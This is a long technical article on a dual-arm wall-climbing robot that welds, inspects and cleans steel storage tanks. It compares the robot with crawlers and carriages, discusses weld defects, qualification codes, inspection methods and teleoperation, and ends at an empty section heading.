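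The number of passes depends on the plate thickness. A tank might have plates 15 mm thick at the bottom and 6 mm at the top, with a 60° groove and a 2 mm gap. A 1.2 mm wire fed at 6 metres per minute would add about 23 square millimetres of metal to the groove's cross-section in each pass. The lowest horizontal seam would then need five or six passes, and the highest seams would need two. Weighted by volume, the average for the whole shell would be about three passes, which means nearly 140 hours of arc time and 420 kg of weld metal.

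If a manual welder's arc burns for a quarter of each shift, welding the shell takes about 550 working hours, or 17 eight-hour shifts for each of four welders. A robot that kept its arc burning half the time would do the work of two welders and take twice as long as the crew of four. Both shares are assumptions, but they show why the time a robot spends changing tools, cleaning and moving matters more for welding than continuous cable power, which CGTN presented as an advantage.

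### Four ways to move the torch

| Method | What guides the torch | Where it works well | What people still do at the wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual welder | Eyes and hands | Almost any joint a person can reach | Everything |
| Carriage on a track | A rail, or the upper edge of the course | Long, regular seams | Set up the carriage and watch the arc |
| Welding crawler (W10) | A driver with a remote control | Seams with a clear path for the wheels | Put the machine on and clean between passes |
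| Two arms on a climbing base | An operator or an AI model | Short, scattered or awkward joints, if the arms are accurate enough | Not reported; probably at least fitting and tacking |

On a new tank, the robot's strongest competitor is the welding carriage. Some models hang from the top edge of the course and roll around the tank, carrying a welding head, a flux supply and a seat for the operator. They can run submerged-arc welding at high currents, and they need little sensing because the plate edge guides them. But a carriage is of little use on a seam halfway up a finished wall or on a door-sized patch.

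RobotPlusPlus's catalogue lists a much smaller robot, the W10, which weighs 10 kg and is about 30 cm long. It welds at 10 to 600 mm/min on walls 4 to 50 mm thick, starts and stops the arc automatically, and uses a sensor to keep its speed steady. According to the undated brochure, a person drove it by remote control and autonomous operation was still in development. At the settings of the earlier example, the heat input would be 0.32 kJ/mm at its top speed and 19 kJ/mm at its lowest. The higher figure is far too much for a weld pool on a wall, so only part of the speed range is useful at those settings.

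The brochure lists 300 watts for the W10, but the arc in the example uses 4,000, so the welding current must come from a separate supply. The dual-arm robot also needs a separate welding supply, and its cable has to carry welding current and probably shielding gas as well as power for its motors. A copper cable thick enough for 200 A weighs about 0.4 kg per metre, so 16 m of it adds more than 6 kg to the load on the magnets.

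The wire also adds weight, because a feeder can push thin wire reliably through only a few metres of hose, so the reel has to be mounted on the robot or hung near it. A 5 kg reel lasts about an hour and a half at the assumed feed rate, and a 15 kg reel nearly five hours. Unless the robot can change the reel itself, someone has to lower the robot or go up to it each time the wire runs out.

### What the arms can do

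A crawler carries its torch along a path close to its wheels. An arm can weave the torch across the groove, follow the round joint where a pipe enters the shell, or weld the underside of a bracket while the base stands beside it. These pipe and bracket joints are much shorter in total than the main seams, but a crawler can't weld them.

This strength is useful for repairs, because the welds are short and scattered. Setting up a carriage for 20 cm of weld would take far longer than welding it.

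Long seams suit the robot less well. If the base stands still and the arm covers 1 m at a time, one circuit of the 30 m tank takes 94 runs. Every start and stop is a likely place for a flaw, because the metal is cold at the start and the weld pool shrinks into a small crater at the end. Driving the base slowly while the arm corrects the torch avoids most of the stops, but then errors in the wheels' motion affect the weld. If the base turns by half a degree, a torch 0.7 m away moves by 6 mm, five times the thickness of the wire.

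Grinding with one hand while welding with the other, an example given by CGTN, could save about 27 hours per pass on the 820 m tank. Welding at 0.3 metres per minute would take 46 hours, and grinding afterwards would take another 27 at 0.5 metres per minute, the rate ROBOT++ gives for its B50 weld-grinding crawler. A grinder working at that rate could keep up with the torch, so doing both at once would take only 46 hours. The humanoid's arm might grind more slowly, though, because the B50 is a different machine that grips the wall with its whole body.

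Grinding with one hand while welding with the other can spoil the weld, though. A grinder shakes the robot and pushes it away from the wall. Suppose the rubber tyres let the upper wheels, 0.6 m above the lower ones, move out by half a millimetre. A torch 1 m above the lower wheels would then move by 0.8 mm, enough to disturb a root pass. Grinding dust can also get into the weld pool, and the draught from the disc can blow away the shielding gas. The most useful arrangement is probably for the second hand to stay idle during the root pass and clean the previous stretch during a filling pass, well away from the arc.

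### Finding and following the seam

A robot first has to locate the groove. The drawings give its rough position, but plates shift and shells are never perfectly round. For a tank between 12 and 45 m across, API allows the radius to be off by up to 19 mm just above the floor. It also allows bulges or dents of up to 13 mm at the seams over a length of 90 cm. A robot that replays a path from the drawings would miss the groove or hold the torch at the wrong distance.

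Many welding robots use a small laser to project a stripe across the groove, which a camera views from an angle. Where the surface drops by a depth *z*, the stripe appears to shift by about *z* · tan *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the laser and the camera. At 30°, a groove 12 mm deep shifts the stripe by 7 mm, so the image shows the groove's shape, width and centre. The sensor usually sits a few centimetres ahead of the arc, away from the worst of the glare. At 300 mm/min, a 40 mm lead gives the controller eight seconds to prepare for a change in the gap. But the controller also needs an exact measurement of how far the robot has moved in that time, which is difficult to get because wheels can slip on a wall.

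The welding arc can serve as a sensor. As the torch weaves from side to side, the current rises when it comes closer to one wall of the groove. If the current peaks are higher on the left than on the right, the torch is too far left and the controller moves it back. This method works through smoke and glare and senses the torch's position right where the metal melts. But it needs a groove with distinct walls, so it gives little guidance on thin plates or in the last pass, when the groove is nearly full.

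Cameras with neural networks have spread quickly because they can recognise seams despite variations in colour, rust and lighting. *Weld Seam Tracking and Detection Robot Based on Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023) describes a wall-climbing robot with four separately driven wheels that let it move sideways as well as forwards. A front camera films the seam, and a neural network locates it, running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The robot follows finished welds for inspection. A 3 mm error would hardly matter for that task, but in welding it would put the wire on the side of the groove instead of at the root.

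Processing speed is a smaller problem than positioning. A torch moving at 300 mm/min travels 0.4 mm in the 80 milliseconds a modest computer might take to process one image. A camera on the base can't measure how far the arm has bent or how much the tyres have compressed, so the torch on a dual-arm robot probably needs its own sensor near the tip.

Engineers have long combined climbing, tracking and welding. *Design and experimental verification of an intelligent wall-climbing welding robot system* (Gui, Deng and colleagues, 2014) presented a magnetic climber that could track a seam and weld it automatically, and reported good tracking accuracy and a large payload. Climbing bases with arms are also becoming more common. *A Wall-Climbing Robot with a Mechanical Arm for Weld Inspection* (2025), by engineers at Harbin Institute of Technology and a nuclear power company, describes a one-armed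 machine that checks the inner walls of large pressure vessels. Because it carries only a probe, it avoids the heat of an arc and the push of a second tool. The dual-arm robot has to cope with both at once, so the inspection robot's success is little evidence that the dual-arm robot can weld.

### What goes wrong in a weld

*Lack of fusion* is the most treacherous flaw. Molten metal touches steel that hasn't melted, so the two don't join. The surface can still look perfect, and inspectors then need ultrasound or X-rays to find the flaw. It happens when the torch points away from one side of the groove, moves too fast or lets the molten pool run ahead of it. API requires complete fusion in tank welds because an unjoined face acts much like a crack. Tracking errors are especially dangerous for a robot because a torch that is a millimetre or two off can leave a smooth bead over a hidden gap.

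*Porosity* means gas bubbles trapped in the metal as it solidifies. Wind, damp, rust, grease and paint cause it. Some bubbles open at the surface as pinholes, and the rest appear on X-ray film as dark, rounded spots. API's 2007 edition allows one surface cluster up to 2.5 mm wide in every 100 mm of weld. A robot's welds high on an exposed shell are prone to porosity because its body doesn't shelter the arc from the wind as a crouching welder's does. A small screen around the torch would help.

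*Undercut* is a groove that the arc melts into the plate beside the weld and leaves unfilled. An inspector can see it and measure it with a gauge. It thins the plate and concentrates stress at the weld's edge. The 2007 limits are 0.4 mm in vertical seams and 0.8 mm in horizontal ones. The stricter limit for vertical seams makes sense because the liquid's pressure mainly stretches the shell around its circumference, which pulls those seams open. Too much current, a wrong torch angle or too fast a weave can cause undercut, and gravity makes it more likely along the upper edge of a horizontal seam.

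A magnetic wall-climber is also prone to *arc blow*. A welding arc is a current flowing through hot gas, so a magnetic field pushes it sideways. The arc visibly flickers, leans to one side and throws off drops of metal. The finished bead wanders, and it often lacks fusion on the side the arc leaned away from.

A magnetic field of a few thousandths of a tesla at the joint can deflect the welding arc, a problem called arc blow, and the magnets under a climbing robot may reach half a tesla. Their field weakens quickly with distance through air, but steel conducts it along the wall. At an open groove, the field leaves the steel to cross the gap where the arc burns. Thin plate lets more of the field escape, so arc blow is probably most severe near the top of the tank, where the wall is thinnest.

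The robot's arms help limit arc blow, but its weight makes the problem worse because it requires stronger magnets. On the previous section's assumptions, the 90 kg robot needs 1,770 N of pull, while a 10 kg crawler like the W10 would need only about 200 N. The crawler's torch sits close to its magnets, though, whereas an arm can keep the torch half a metre or more away. Operators can also reduce arc blow by shortening the arc, moving the return-current clamp, or using alternating current, which makes the arc less sensitive to magnetic fields. The April coverage did not mention arc blow, and a test weld with the robot's own magnets in place would show how serious it is.

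### AI welding robots in 2025 and 2026

The best recent figures come from factories. People's Daily Online's *China's robots move from stage to shop floor* (2026) describes steel-plant robots from a subsidiary of the construction group CSCEC. A laser vision system keeps their positioning errors within 1 mm, and more than 99.5% of welds pass at the first check. If that share applied to seam length, about 4 m of the hypothetical tank's 820 m of seam would need repair. The company has built a library of over 1,000 welding templates, and switching to another standard part takes 3 to 8 minutes instead of hours of reprogramming. These figures come from the company, and its factory robots can weld standard parts indoors from a firm base.

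Many of these systems offer "adaptive welding", which means changing the settings as the joint changes. A 12 mm plate with a 60° groove and a 2 mm gap needs about 107 square millimetres of weld metal. If the gap opens to 3 mm, it needs 119, which is 11% more. A robot that measures the gap can slow down or feed more wire, within the heat limits of the welding procedure, to avoid the hollow that a constant speed and wire feed would leave.

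In June 2026, the offshore engineering company COOEC began using welding robots in Tianjin to make parts for oil and gas platforms. *China's first homegrown offshore welding robots begin operations in Tianjin* (闫, 2026) lists AI visual recognition, path planning and adaptive welding among their functions. *China's first self-developed marine welding robot system enters service* (Global Times, 2026) reports that COOEC finished assembling the system in August 2025, then spent nearly ten months adjusting and validating it on site. A robot that carries its own base up a wall is unlikely to need less time than this factory installation, which has a load capacity of 30 tonnes.

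Other companies are quickly deploying new welding technology. Xinhua's *At your service* (2026) reported in July that a Chinese startup's embodied-AI welder was already working in more than ten factories that make ships, steel structures and bridges. Naval Today's *HII, HD Hyundai bring intelligent welding to Ingalls shipyard* (2026) reported that the US shipbuilder HII and South Korea's HD Hyundai brought "intelligent welding" to an American naval yard in August.

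The dual-arm robot's closest rival is a four-legged prototype from Japan's Kawasaki Heavy Industries that climbs ships' hulls and welds them. Kawasaki showed it on 6 October 2026. It measures 60 by 44 by 29 cm and holds on with electromagnets (Dubey, 2026, *4 Legged Robot That Can Climb Ship Hulls For Welding & Painting*). It uses cameras and other sensors to inspect the seam and determine how much welding is needed. Electromagnets are easy to switch off for each step, but Kawasaki has to plan for power cuts.

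Kawasaki intends to train the robot's AI on the experience of veteran welders. It plans trials at its Sakaide shipyard in 2027 and practical use in 2028. RobotPlusPlus had a machine on a construction site two years before that date, though people mostly steered it by hand.

### Before a procedure may be used

Before starting work, a tank builder has to test its welding procedure, not just check that a seam looks good. The builder first writes the procedure, which sets out the steel, joint shape, filler metal, current, voltage and the allowed range of each setting. Someone then welds a test plate to those instructions. A laboratory cuts samples from the plate and usually bends some and pulls others apart, according to Ward Vessel and Exchanger's *ASME Section IX*. The builder keeps the settings and results as a qualification record.

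API's 2007 edition requires this for tanks and takes most of the rules from Section IX of the boiler code of ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. ASME sorts the settings by how much they affect the weld's strength, and changing an "essential" one requires a new test. In a table from the 2019 code, ASME counts a drop in preheat of more than 55 °C as essential but a change of welding position as nonessential. A procedure tested on a flat plate can therefore also cover a wall, but the welder has to pass a separate test in the positions the job requires.

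For tanks designed for metal temperatures below 10 °C, API requires impact tests on the weld metal of vertical joints. In these tests, a swinging hammer breaks a notched sample. If a machine or a person with a wire-fed torch welds those joints, the builder must also test the steel right beside the weld, where heat may have made the grains coarse. This rule would apply to a robot with a wire torch. Depending on the strength of the steel, the samples must absorb an average of at least 20, 27 or 34 joules, with more for very thick plates.

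The person operating the machine must also pass a test. API classes that person as a welding operator, and a test taken for one tank builder does not qualify an operator to work for another. RobotPlusPlus, which runs its robots as a service for some Chinese owners, according to ROBOT++, might therefore have to requalify its operators with every new builder. ASME also requires a new test when an operator of machine welding switches from watching the arc directly to watching it remotely, as someone steering the dual-arm robot through a headset would.

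API also requires the builder to stamp each welder's or operator's mark beside the seam at least every metre, or to keep a record of who welded each seam. A robot could keep a much fuller record, with the current, voltage and speed for every millimetre. It would be harder to decide whose mark belongs on a seam that a person began and an AI model finished.

China's construction ministry (住房和城乡建设部) sets rules for building upright cylindrical steel tanks in *GB 50128-2014 立式圆筒形钢制焊接储罐施工规范* (2014), which took effect in January 2015. The standard has a chapter on qualifying welding procedures and an appendix on test pieces for T-shaped joints, like the one between shell and floor. Chinese builders generally run the tests to the standard for pressure equipment, *NB/T 47014-2023 Welding procedure qualification for pressure equipments* (2023), which covers stick, gas-shielded, submerged-arc and electrogas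 welding, according to Code of China. European tank builders also use separate standards for tanks and welding tests. TWI, a British welding institute, pairs the European tank standard EN 14015 with others for testing procedures and welders.

The 14th edition of API's *Welded Tanks for Oil Storage* (2025) has replaced the 2007 and 2016 editions, so the numerical limits may have changed. A builder who wants to use the dual-arm robot would have to check the current text and agree on the tests with the tank's buyer. The most informative test would be to have the robot weld an upright plate while clinging to the same steel, with its magnets on and its arms stretched out, because welding a loose plate on a workshop bench would not reveal arc blow or a swaying base.

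## Inspecting the welds and removing rust before painting

A qualified procedure shows that a welder or robot can make a sound weld, but inspectors still have to check each tank's seams, and a crew has to clean the steel before painting. Crawlers did both jobs before the dual-arm robot, and their makers have published working rates. As of early December 2026, RobotPlusPlus had not published an inspection speed, detection rate or cleaning rate for the dual-arm robot.

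CCTV+ listed flaw detection among the robot's tasks, and CGTN listed non-destructive testing. Neither said which test the robot uses. This matters because some tests need access to both sides of a wall.

### What each test can find

Inspectors first check the weld by eye, which catches undercut, surface pores, overlap and a badly shaped cap, but nothing below the surface. A camera on a robot arm could do much of this work if it had good light and a close view. In an image 4,000 pixels wide that covers 20 cm of steel, each pixel covers 0.05 mm, and a tight crack can be narrower than that. A flat picture also doesn't show depth, so to check a 0.4 mm limit on undercut, the arm would need a gauge or the kind of laser stripe that welding robots use to find the groove.

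Magnetic-particle testing finds cracks too fine to see. The inspector magnetises the steel with a yoke, a horseshoe-shaped electromagnet, and dusts the weld with iron powder. A crack forces some of the field out of the steel, and the powder gathers there in a visible line. The method finds only cracks at or just below the surface that run across the field, so the inspector tests each spot in two directions. The dual-arm robot could hold the yoke in one hand and apply powder with the other while a camera watches. The robot's magnets also magnetise the wall, though, and may attract the powder or distort the pattern. Penetrant testing avoids that problem by using a coloured liquid that seeps into open cracks, but the liquid needs time to soak in and runs down a vertical wall.

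Ultrasound looks inside the metal. A probe sends a pulse into the plate and times the echo:

*d* = *v t* / 2

where *d* is the depth of the reflecting surface, *v* the speed of sound in steel (about 5,900 metres per second) and *t* the time between pulse and echo. In a 12 mm plate, the echo from the back returns after about 4 millionths of a second. An early echo means that the plate is thinner than it should be or has a flaw inside.

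To test a weld, the inspector places a probe on the plate beside it and sends sound in at an angle. A flat flaw reflects sound like a mirror, so a beam at a poor angle can miss it. In a 60° groove, each face leans 30° from upright, so a beam at 60° hits unfused metal on the far face squarely and bounces straight back. On a 12 mm plate, this beam reaches the back surface 21 mm from the probe and returns to the front at 42 mm. The probe therefore has to move back and forth over a strip of clean, smooth steel about 5 cm wide. A phased-array probe, which steers its beam by firing many small elements in sequence, needs less of this movement.

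Ordinary ultrasonic probes need gel or water between the probe and the steel, because even a thin film of air reflects almost all the sound. An arm would have to press the probe flat against the wall and supply the liquid continuously. An arm with a force sensor is well suited to this because the push is small and the probe needs access from only one side. Electromagnetic probes need no gel or water because they generate the sound in the steel itself, but their signals are weaker.

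X-rays show flaws as differences in darkness on a film or digital detector. They are good at finding gas bubbles and trapped slag, which leave less steel in the beam's path. If each millimetre of steel absorbs about a tenth of the beam, a 1 mm bubble lets roughly 10% more radiation through. A crack 0.02 mm wide lying across the beam lets only 0.2% more through, so X-rays can miss cracks, the flaws that weaken a weld most.

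The X-ray source and the detector must also be on opposite sides of the weld. *A Dual-Robot Digital Radiographic Inspection System for Rocket Tank Welds*, by engineers at Harbin Institute of Technology and a Shanghai aerospace institute, describes a system that uses two robots for this. Both arms of the wall-climbing robot are on the same side of the shell, so it would need a second robot inside the tank. The "flaw detection" in the April coverage was therefore most likely ultrasonic or visual.

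### What the codes require

*EN 14015* (2004), the European tank standard as published by the Swedish standards institute SIS, requires inspectors to examine all the shell's edge-to-edge welds by eye and to test a share of them by X-ray or ultrasound. On stronger steels, it also requires a magnetic-particle or penetrant test wherever builders have removed a temporary bracket, and along the welds that attach stiffening rings to the shell. These places are small and scattered, and some are awkward to reach, so a robot arm would be more useful there than on a long, straight seam.

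American practice relies on spot checks. GOSP75, an engineer on the forum Eng-Tips, quoted API's rule for vertical seams, which requires one X-ray image in the first 3 m that each welder completes for each joint type and plate thickness. In *API 650 RT Requirements*, qaqcmpm (2011) quoted the follow-up rule, which adds an image for about every further 30 m. GOSP75's project had five welders and seven thicknesses, so the first rule would require 35 images if all five welded every thickness. It would require seven if one robot operator did all the welding.

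The rule makes sense if a welder who starts well usually continues well. Wrong settings on a robot would also show up in the first 3 m, but a robot losing the groove at a single badly fitted plate might not. A buyer who accepts robot welds would be wise to ask for more images than the minimum.

The 13th edition of the API standard, published in 2020, includes an annex on using ultrasound instead of X-rays. Ultrasound suits a robot that can reach only one side.

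The English version of the *Code for construction and acceptance of vertical cylindrical steel welded storage tanks* (2014), from China's Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development, requires any test at a T-shaped junction, where a vertical seam meets a horizontal one, to include 300 mm of both seams. The hypothetical tank in the previous section, with eight courses of ten plates, has 140 of these junctions. A quality inspector on site chooses where to test. If a flaw lies within 75 mm of the end of the tested length, the crew has to test another 300 mm on that side.

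The code also allows a more advanced ultrasonic method, time-of-flight diffraction, on plates thicker than 12 mm. Two probes face each other across the weld, and the faint waves that spread from the tips of a flaw show its depth and height. Signals travelling along the surface can hide shallow flaws, which matters more on thin plate. If the hypothetical shell tapers evenly from 15 mm to 6 mm, only its lowest three courses are thick enough for this method.

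After a failed test, the crew has to remove at least 50 mm of weld, repair it and repeat the same test. A robot therefore has to record a flaw's position accurately enough for someone to find it again. If its wheels slip by 1% over 10 m, the recorded position is off by 10 cm, and the crew could grind out sound weld and leave the flaw in place. Marking the flaw with paint would be a simple safeguard.

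### Should the robot inspect its own welds?

Xinhua reports that the dual-arm robot welds with one arm and scans for flaws with the other. This scan can't replace the final inspection because it happens too soon after welding. At a welding speed of 300 mm/min, a probe half a metre behind the torch passes over each point 100 seconds after the arc, when the metal is probably still too hot for ordinary probes and gel. Some cracks also form hours or days later, as hydrogen trapped in the weld diffuses through hard steel.

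If a camera or heat-resistant probe finds a flaw in the root pass, the robot can grind it out before several more layers cover it. Repairing the same flaw after the cap is finished means cutting through the whole weld.

Using the welding robot for the final inspection is riskier because one error could affect both jobs. Suppose the robot's seam tracker places the groove 3 mm too far to one side. The torch leaves one edge unfused, and if the probe relies on the same tracker, its beam will also be 3 mm off and may miss the gap. The builder also has an interest in passing its own welds. The robot could still carry the probe for the final test, but it would be sensible to measure its position separately, use a different operator and have the inspector check the probe on a steel block with known flaws just before the test.

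A person still has to judge the result. Under the international certification scheme ISO 9712, a level 1 technician can carry out a test under supervision, while a level 2 technician can also interpret and report the result. A robot and its driver can take over much of the level 1 work, but someone qualified to level 2 has to decide whether an echo is a crack or the edge of the weld bead, and sign the report. Code of China's *Nondestructive Testing of Pressure Equipments* lists 13 parts of the Chinese testing standard. One covers general requirements and the others cover individual methods, but none is specifically about robots.

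### How reliable robotic inspection is

Robots have made more progress in measuring wall thickness than in judging welds. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Sees First-ever Intelligent Inspection* (2026) describes a field test on 2 September in which a robot moved by itself along the outside of a pressure vessel and sent back a continuous record of wall thickness. In Hong Kong, the government's engineering department planned a trial of a magnetic crawler for inspecting the inside of tanks. According to EMSD's *The technical scheme of the development project*, the crawler has one module for measuring thickness and a phased-array module for detecting flaws.

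RobotPlusPlus's inspection crawler, the I10, takes more than 1,500 readings an hour, according to the company's brochure. The brochure also lists a "testing area" of 0.01 mm. Since that is a length, not an area, it is probably the smallest change in thickness the sensor displays rather than its measurement error.

Paint alone can cause a much larger error. Sound travels through paint at perhaps 2,400 metres per second, so a simple gauge that measures 0.4 mm of paint as if it were steel reads about 1 mm too thick. If corrosion removes 0.1 mm of the wall a year, that error hides ten years of damage. Better gauges avoid this error by measuring the time between two successive echoes from the back of the plate, since both echoes cross the paint the same number of times.

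Even accurate readings can miss local damage. Measuring a 1,500 m² shell on a 10 cm grid requires 150,000 readings, which would take the I10 about 100 hours. A corrosion pit 2 cm across has only a 3% chance of lying under one of them. To be sure of hitting every such pit, the robot would need a reading every 14 mm, which would take about 5,000 hours. Spaced readings are good for tracking the even thinning of a plate, but finding pits requires a continuous scan or a camera to locate the spots the probe should measure.

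For welds, the most important figures are the share of real flaws that the system finds and the number of false alarms. Measuring both requires test plates with known flaws. To show with 95% confidence that a system finds at least 90% of flaws of a given kind and size, it has to find 29 out of 29, because a system that finds only 90% would do this less than 5% of the time. If the robot checks the hypothetical tank's 820 m of seam in 30 cm lengths and wrongly flags 2% of them, inspectors have to recheck about 55 sound lengths.

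### Why paint fails on badly prepared steel

Paint protects steel only where it sticks. New plates often carry mill scale, a brittle layer of iron oxide left by hot rolling. The scale cracks as the plate bends or warms, takes the paint with it and speeds up corrosion of the steel exposed in the cracks. Old rust is weak and porous, so paint applied over it can come off when the rust crumbles. Salt, which can be present even on steel that looks clean, draws water through the paint and raises blisters.

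Painters also need a rough surface, called a profile, because paint grips small peaks and valleys better than smooth metal. If the surface is too rough, a thin coat can leave the highest peaks almost bare.

The standard ISO 8501-1 grades cleanliness by eye, with descriptions and photographs. Its Sa grades are for blast cleaning:

- *Sa 1* removes only loose scale, rust and paint.
- *Sa 2* removes most of the rest as well.
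- *Sa 2½*, a common requirement for long-lasting coatings, leaves at most slight stains in spots or stripes.
- *Sa 3* leaves steel with an even metallic colour.

Hand and power tool cleaning is graded St 2 or St 3. The water-jetting scale is numbered in reverse, from WJ-4 for light cleaning to WJ-1 for the cleanest surface. The ROBOT++ brochure lists "SA 3", a blast-cleaning grade, for the B50, which is a grinder, so a buyer should ask what the company means by it. Painters also have to measure invisible salt and the depth of the surface profile separately, because a visual grade covers neither.

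### Grinding, abrasive and water

Grinders and rotating wire tools suit small areas. They can smooth a weld, remove spattered metal and round off sharp edges, where wet paint tends to thin out. But a worn disc can polish the steel instead of roughening it, or smear rust into the surface. RobotPlusPlus has a crawler with a bristle tool that strikes the steel and leaves a profile of more than 40 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The brochure recommends this method for small areas and repairs.

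Abrasive blasting fires steel shot or grit at the wall, which removes mill scale and creates a surface profile in one operation. The company's B10 crawler does this inside an enclosed head that collects the shot for reuse. It cleans 11 m² an hour to better than Sa 2½, leaves a profile of 50 to 90 micrometres and uses up 100 g of shot per square metre. An open blasting nozzle can scatter tens of kilograms per square metre.

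High-pressure water strips paint and rust and washes off salt. It makes no dust, and the company's crawlers vacuum up the water and debris. It hardly roughens the steel, but it can uncover the profile under old paint, so it suits repainting an old tank. The brochure recommends abrasive for new plates and badly corroded tanks. Wet steel starts to rust again within hours, so painters have to start soon after.

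A water jet pushes back hard on whatever holds it. At a pressure *p*, water of density *ρ* leaves the nozzle at about √(2*p*/*ρ*), and the recoil is that speed times the mass of water leaving per second. At 2,500 bar and 30 litres a minute, both within the brochure's range for the V40 crawler, the speed is about 700 metres per second and the recoil is about 350 N, three and a half times the bristle tool's 100 N maximum. An arm light enough for a 90 kg robot would have difficulty holding such a jet when fully extended, so grinding and bristle tools are more plausible for the dual-arm robot.

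### Cleaning a shell of 1,500 square metres

The table applies published rates to a hypothetical tank 30 m across and 16 m high, with an outer wall of about 1,500 m². The times are illustrative and assume that the machines never stop.

| Task | Machine | Published rate | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blast the whole shell with abrasive | B10 crawler | 11 m²/h | 136 hours |
| Clean the whole shell with water | Maker's water-blasting crawlers | 35 m²/h on average | 43 hours |
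| Clean the whole shell with a one-armed climber | Research robot described below | 20–30 m²/h | 50–75 hours |
| Blast only the strips along 820 m of seam | B10 crawler | 11 m²/h | 13 hours |
| Grind 820 m of seam | B50 crawler | 0.5 m/min | 27 hours |
| Measure thickness every 10 cm | I10 crawler | 1,500 readings/h | 100 hours |
| Any of these tasks | Dual-arm robot | None published | Unknown |

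The B10 looks slow on a whole shell because its maker designed it for weld seams, with a head that covers a band only 16 to 18 cm wide. A new tank built from plates that were already blasted and primed may need cleaning only on the bare strips along its seams, which the B10 could finish in two shifts.

For water blasting, the average of 35 m²/h is a better guide than the 30 to 100 m²/h in the V40 brochure, because the rate depends on the coating, the water pressure and the operator's skill. Ma reported that the company claims its hull-cleaning robot is five times as efficient as manual methods. If that refers to the same average, a manual worker or crew would clean about 7 m²/h.

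Fast cleaning helps only if painters can keep up. Cleaning at 35 m²/h for an eight-hour shift exposes 280 m² of bare steel, almost a fifth of the shell, and painters would have to coat it before it rusts again.

The dual-arm robot has competition even as an all-in-one machine for open stretches of wall, because other companies' crawlers already combine these steps. Xinhua's *China propels robots onto industrial frontlines with real-world applications* (2026) describes a machine from the Tianjin company BingooRobot that plans its own route on a petrochemical tank, then removes rust, inspects and sprays. Seetao's *Sinochem Sanjian completed the overseas premiere of the wall-climbing robot* (2026) reports on a crawler that blasted and painted a storage tank at a refinery site in Angola.

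### Scattered spots

Arms should help most where rust appears in patches or around fittings. A crawler's cleaning head, often about 30 cm wide, needs a clear, nearly flat surface and strips intact paint along with the rust. An arm can treat a small patch, taper the edge of the surrounding paint so the new coat blends in, and reach beside a bracket that blocks a crawler's wheels.

The best evidence for this comes from another robot. *Design and application of an intelligent rust removal robot system* describes a magnetic climber with one six-joint arm, a tool that presses with constant force and a blasting unit that recycles its abrasive. In experiments, it cleaned 20 to 30 m² an hour to the Sa 2½ grade. It also treated stiffening rings and wind girders, the ledges that brace a shell against the wind, but needed special equipment to get past them. The results show that an arm on a climbing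 base can clean well and quickly, and that one arm may be enough.

Ma also reported the company's claim that its flagship crawler can cover more than 98% of a ship's hull. This claim is consistent with spot work making up a large share of ship repair, because a crawler may be able to reach a patch of rust but be poorly suited to treating it.

If the dual-arm robot took two minutes to reach and line up with each 0.1 m² patch on the hypothetical tank, then three minutes to grind it, it could treat 200 patches in about 17 hours. Stripping the whole shell with a water-blasting crawler would take 43 hours and leave 1,500 m² to repaint instead of 20 m². With these assumed times, spot work is faster for up to about 500 patches, or just over 3% of the shell's area. Above that, spot work may still be preferable because it saves paint.

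Changing tools could use up much of that advantage. At the company's factory in Jiujiang, a Jiangxi Daily reporter watched a worker replace a robot's rust-removal module with a spray module in under three minutes. If the dual-arm robot also needs a worker for this, it has to come down for every change. A round trip from an average height of 8 m at 10 m per minute, plus a three-minute change, takes 4.6 minutes. Switching from grinder to sprayer and back for each of 200 patches would add about 30 hours. Grinding all the patches before painting any avoids this delay, but the first ones may rust again before they are painted. With a grinder on one arm and a spray head on the other, the robot could finish each patch before moving on, as long as it lets the dust settle and wipes the steel before painting.

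## Operating the arms from a distance

CCTV's reporter said that with the wearable controls and VR headset from the April demonstration, a person could sit safely in an office and steer a robot hundreds of metres up, its arms copying the operator's one to one. Xu similarly described to Xinhua an operator in a cool control room moving a wrist and the robot on the wall mirroring it. The setup was simpler at a July demonstration at the company's factory, where, according to Jiangxi Daily, the operator sat three metres from a mock chemical tank with a handheld terminal and used a camera inside the tank to watch a robot grind.

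### From the operator's arm to the robot's

The system first has to measure how the operator moves. CCTV did not explain how the worn device does this. Many VR systems track the position and orientation of a controller in each hand. Others use an exoskeleton, a light frame worn on the arms with a sensor at each joint. *Vision in Action* (2025) describes a full-size, two-arm exoskeleton with joints that correspond to the robot's, so the robot can use the measured angles directly.

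A robot arm with six joints can't copy all seven degrees of freedom of a human arm, so "one to one" probably means that the tool moves the same distance as the hand. A worn frame with six joints per arm would also work, because the wearer's arm has one more degree of freedom than the frame.

If the system tracks only the hands, a computer has to find joint angles that put the tool in the matching place, a calculation called inverse kinematics. For a simplified arm with just a shoulder and an elbow, the elbow angle *γ* follows from

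cos *γ* = (*a*² + *b*² − *r*²) / (2*ab*)

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the upper arm and forearm and *r* is the distance from shoulder to tool. Suppose both parts are 35 cm long. Moving the tool from 50 to 51 cm away opens the elbow by about 2.4°. The last centimetre before the arm is straight, from 69 to 70 cm, takes 19°. A slow, steady hand movement can therefore demand a sudden swing of the elbow when the arm is nearly stretched out. Yoon, Park and Ahn (2025), in *Comparing dynamic viewpoint control techniques for teleoperated robotic welding in construction*, dealt with this by limiting the speed of each joint. Their controllers also vibrated when the operator reached further than the robot could.

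Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built a system much like the one CCTV showed, with a VR headset and two six-joint arms. They convert hand movement into tool movement with

*p*ᵣ = *s* (*p*ₕ − *p*ₕ₀) + *p*ᵣ₀

where *p*ₕ and *p*ᵣ are the positions of the hand and the tool, *p*ₕ₀ and *p*ᵣ₀ are their positions at the start of the movement, and *s* is the scale. Direct copying means *s* = 1. An arm responds only while the operator squeezes a grip button. An operator who runs out of room can let go, bring the hand back and squeeze again, much like lifting a finger from a laptop's trackpad.

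The computer sends the arms a new command 50 times a second, and motors move the joints. A camera sends pictures of the result back to the operator, who keeps correcting the movement.

With both hands busy, the operator also needs some way to drive the base. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team studied this problem on robots that work at tables in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026). Moving an item from the floor to a table took 35.7 seconds when the operator used the hand controllers to steer each part of the robot in turn, and 16.7 seconds when the headset steered the base and head and a computer positioned the waist. On a tank wall, steering the wheels with the head would be risky, because a glance at the cable could set the robot rolling. A foot pedal or a second operator would be safer.

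### What the operator has to see

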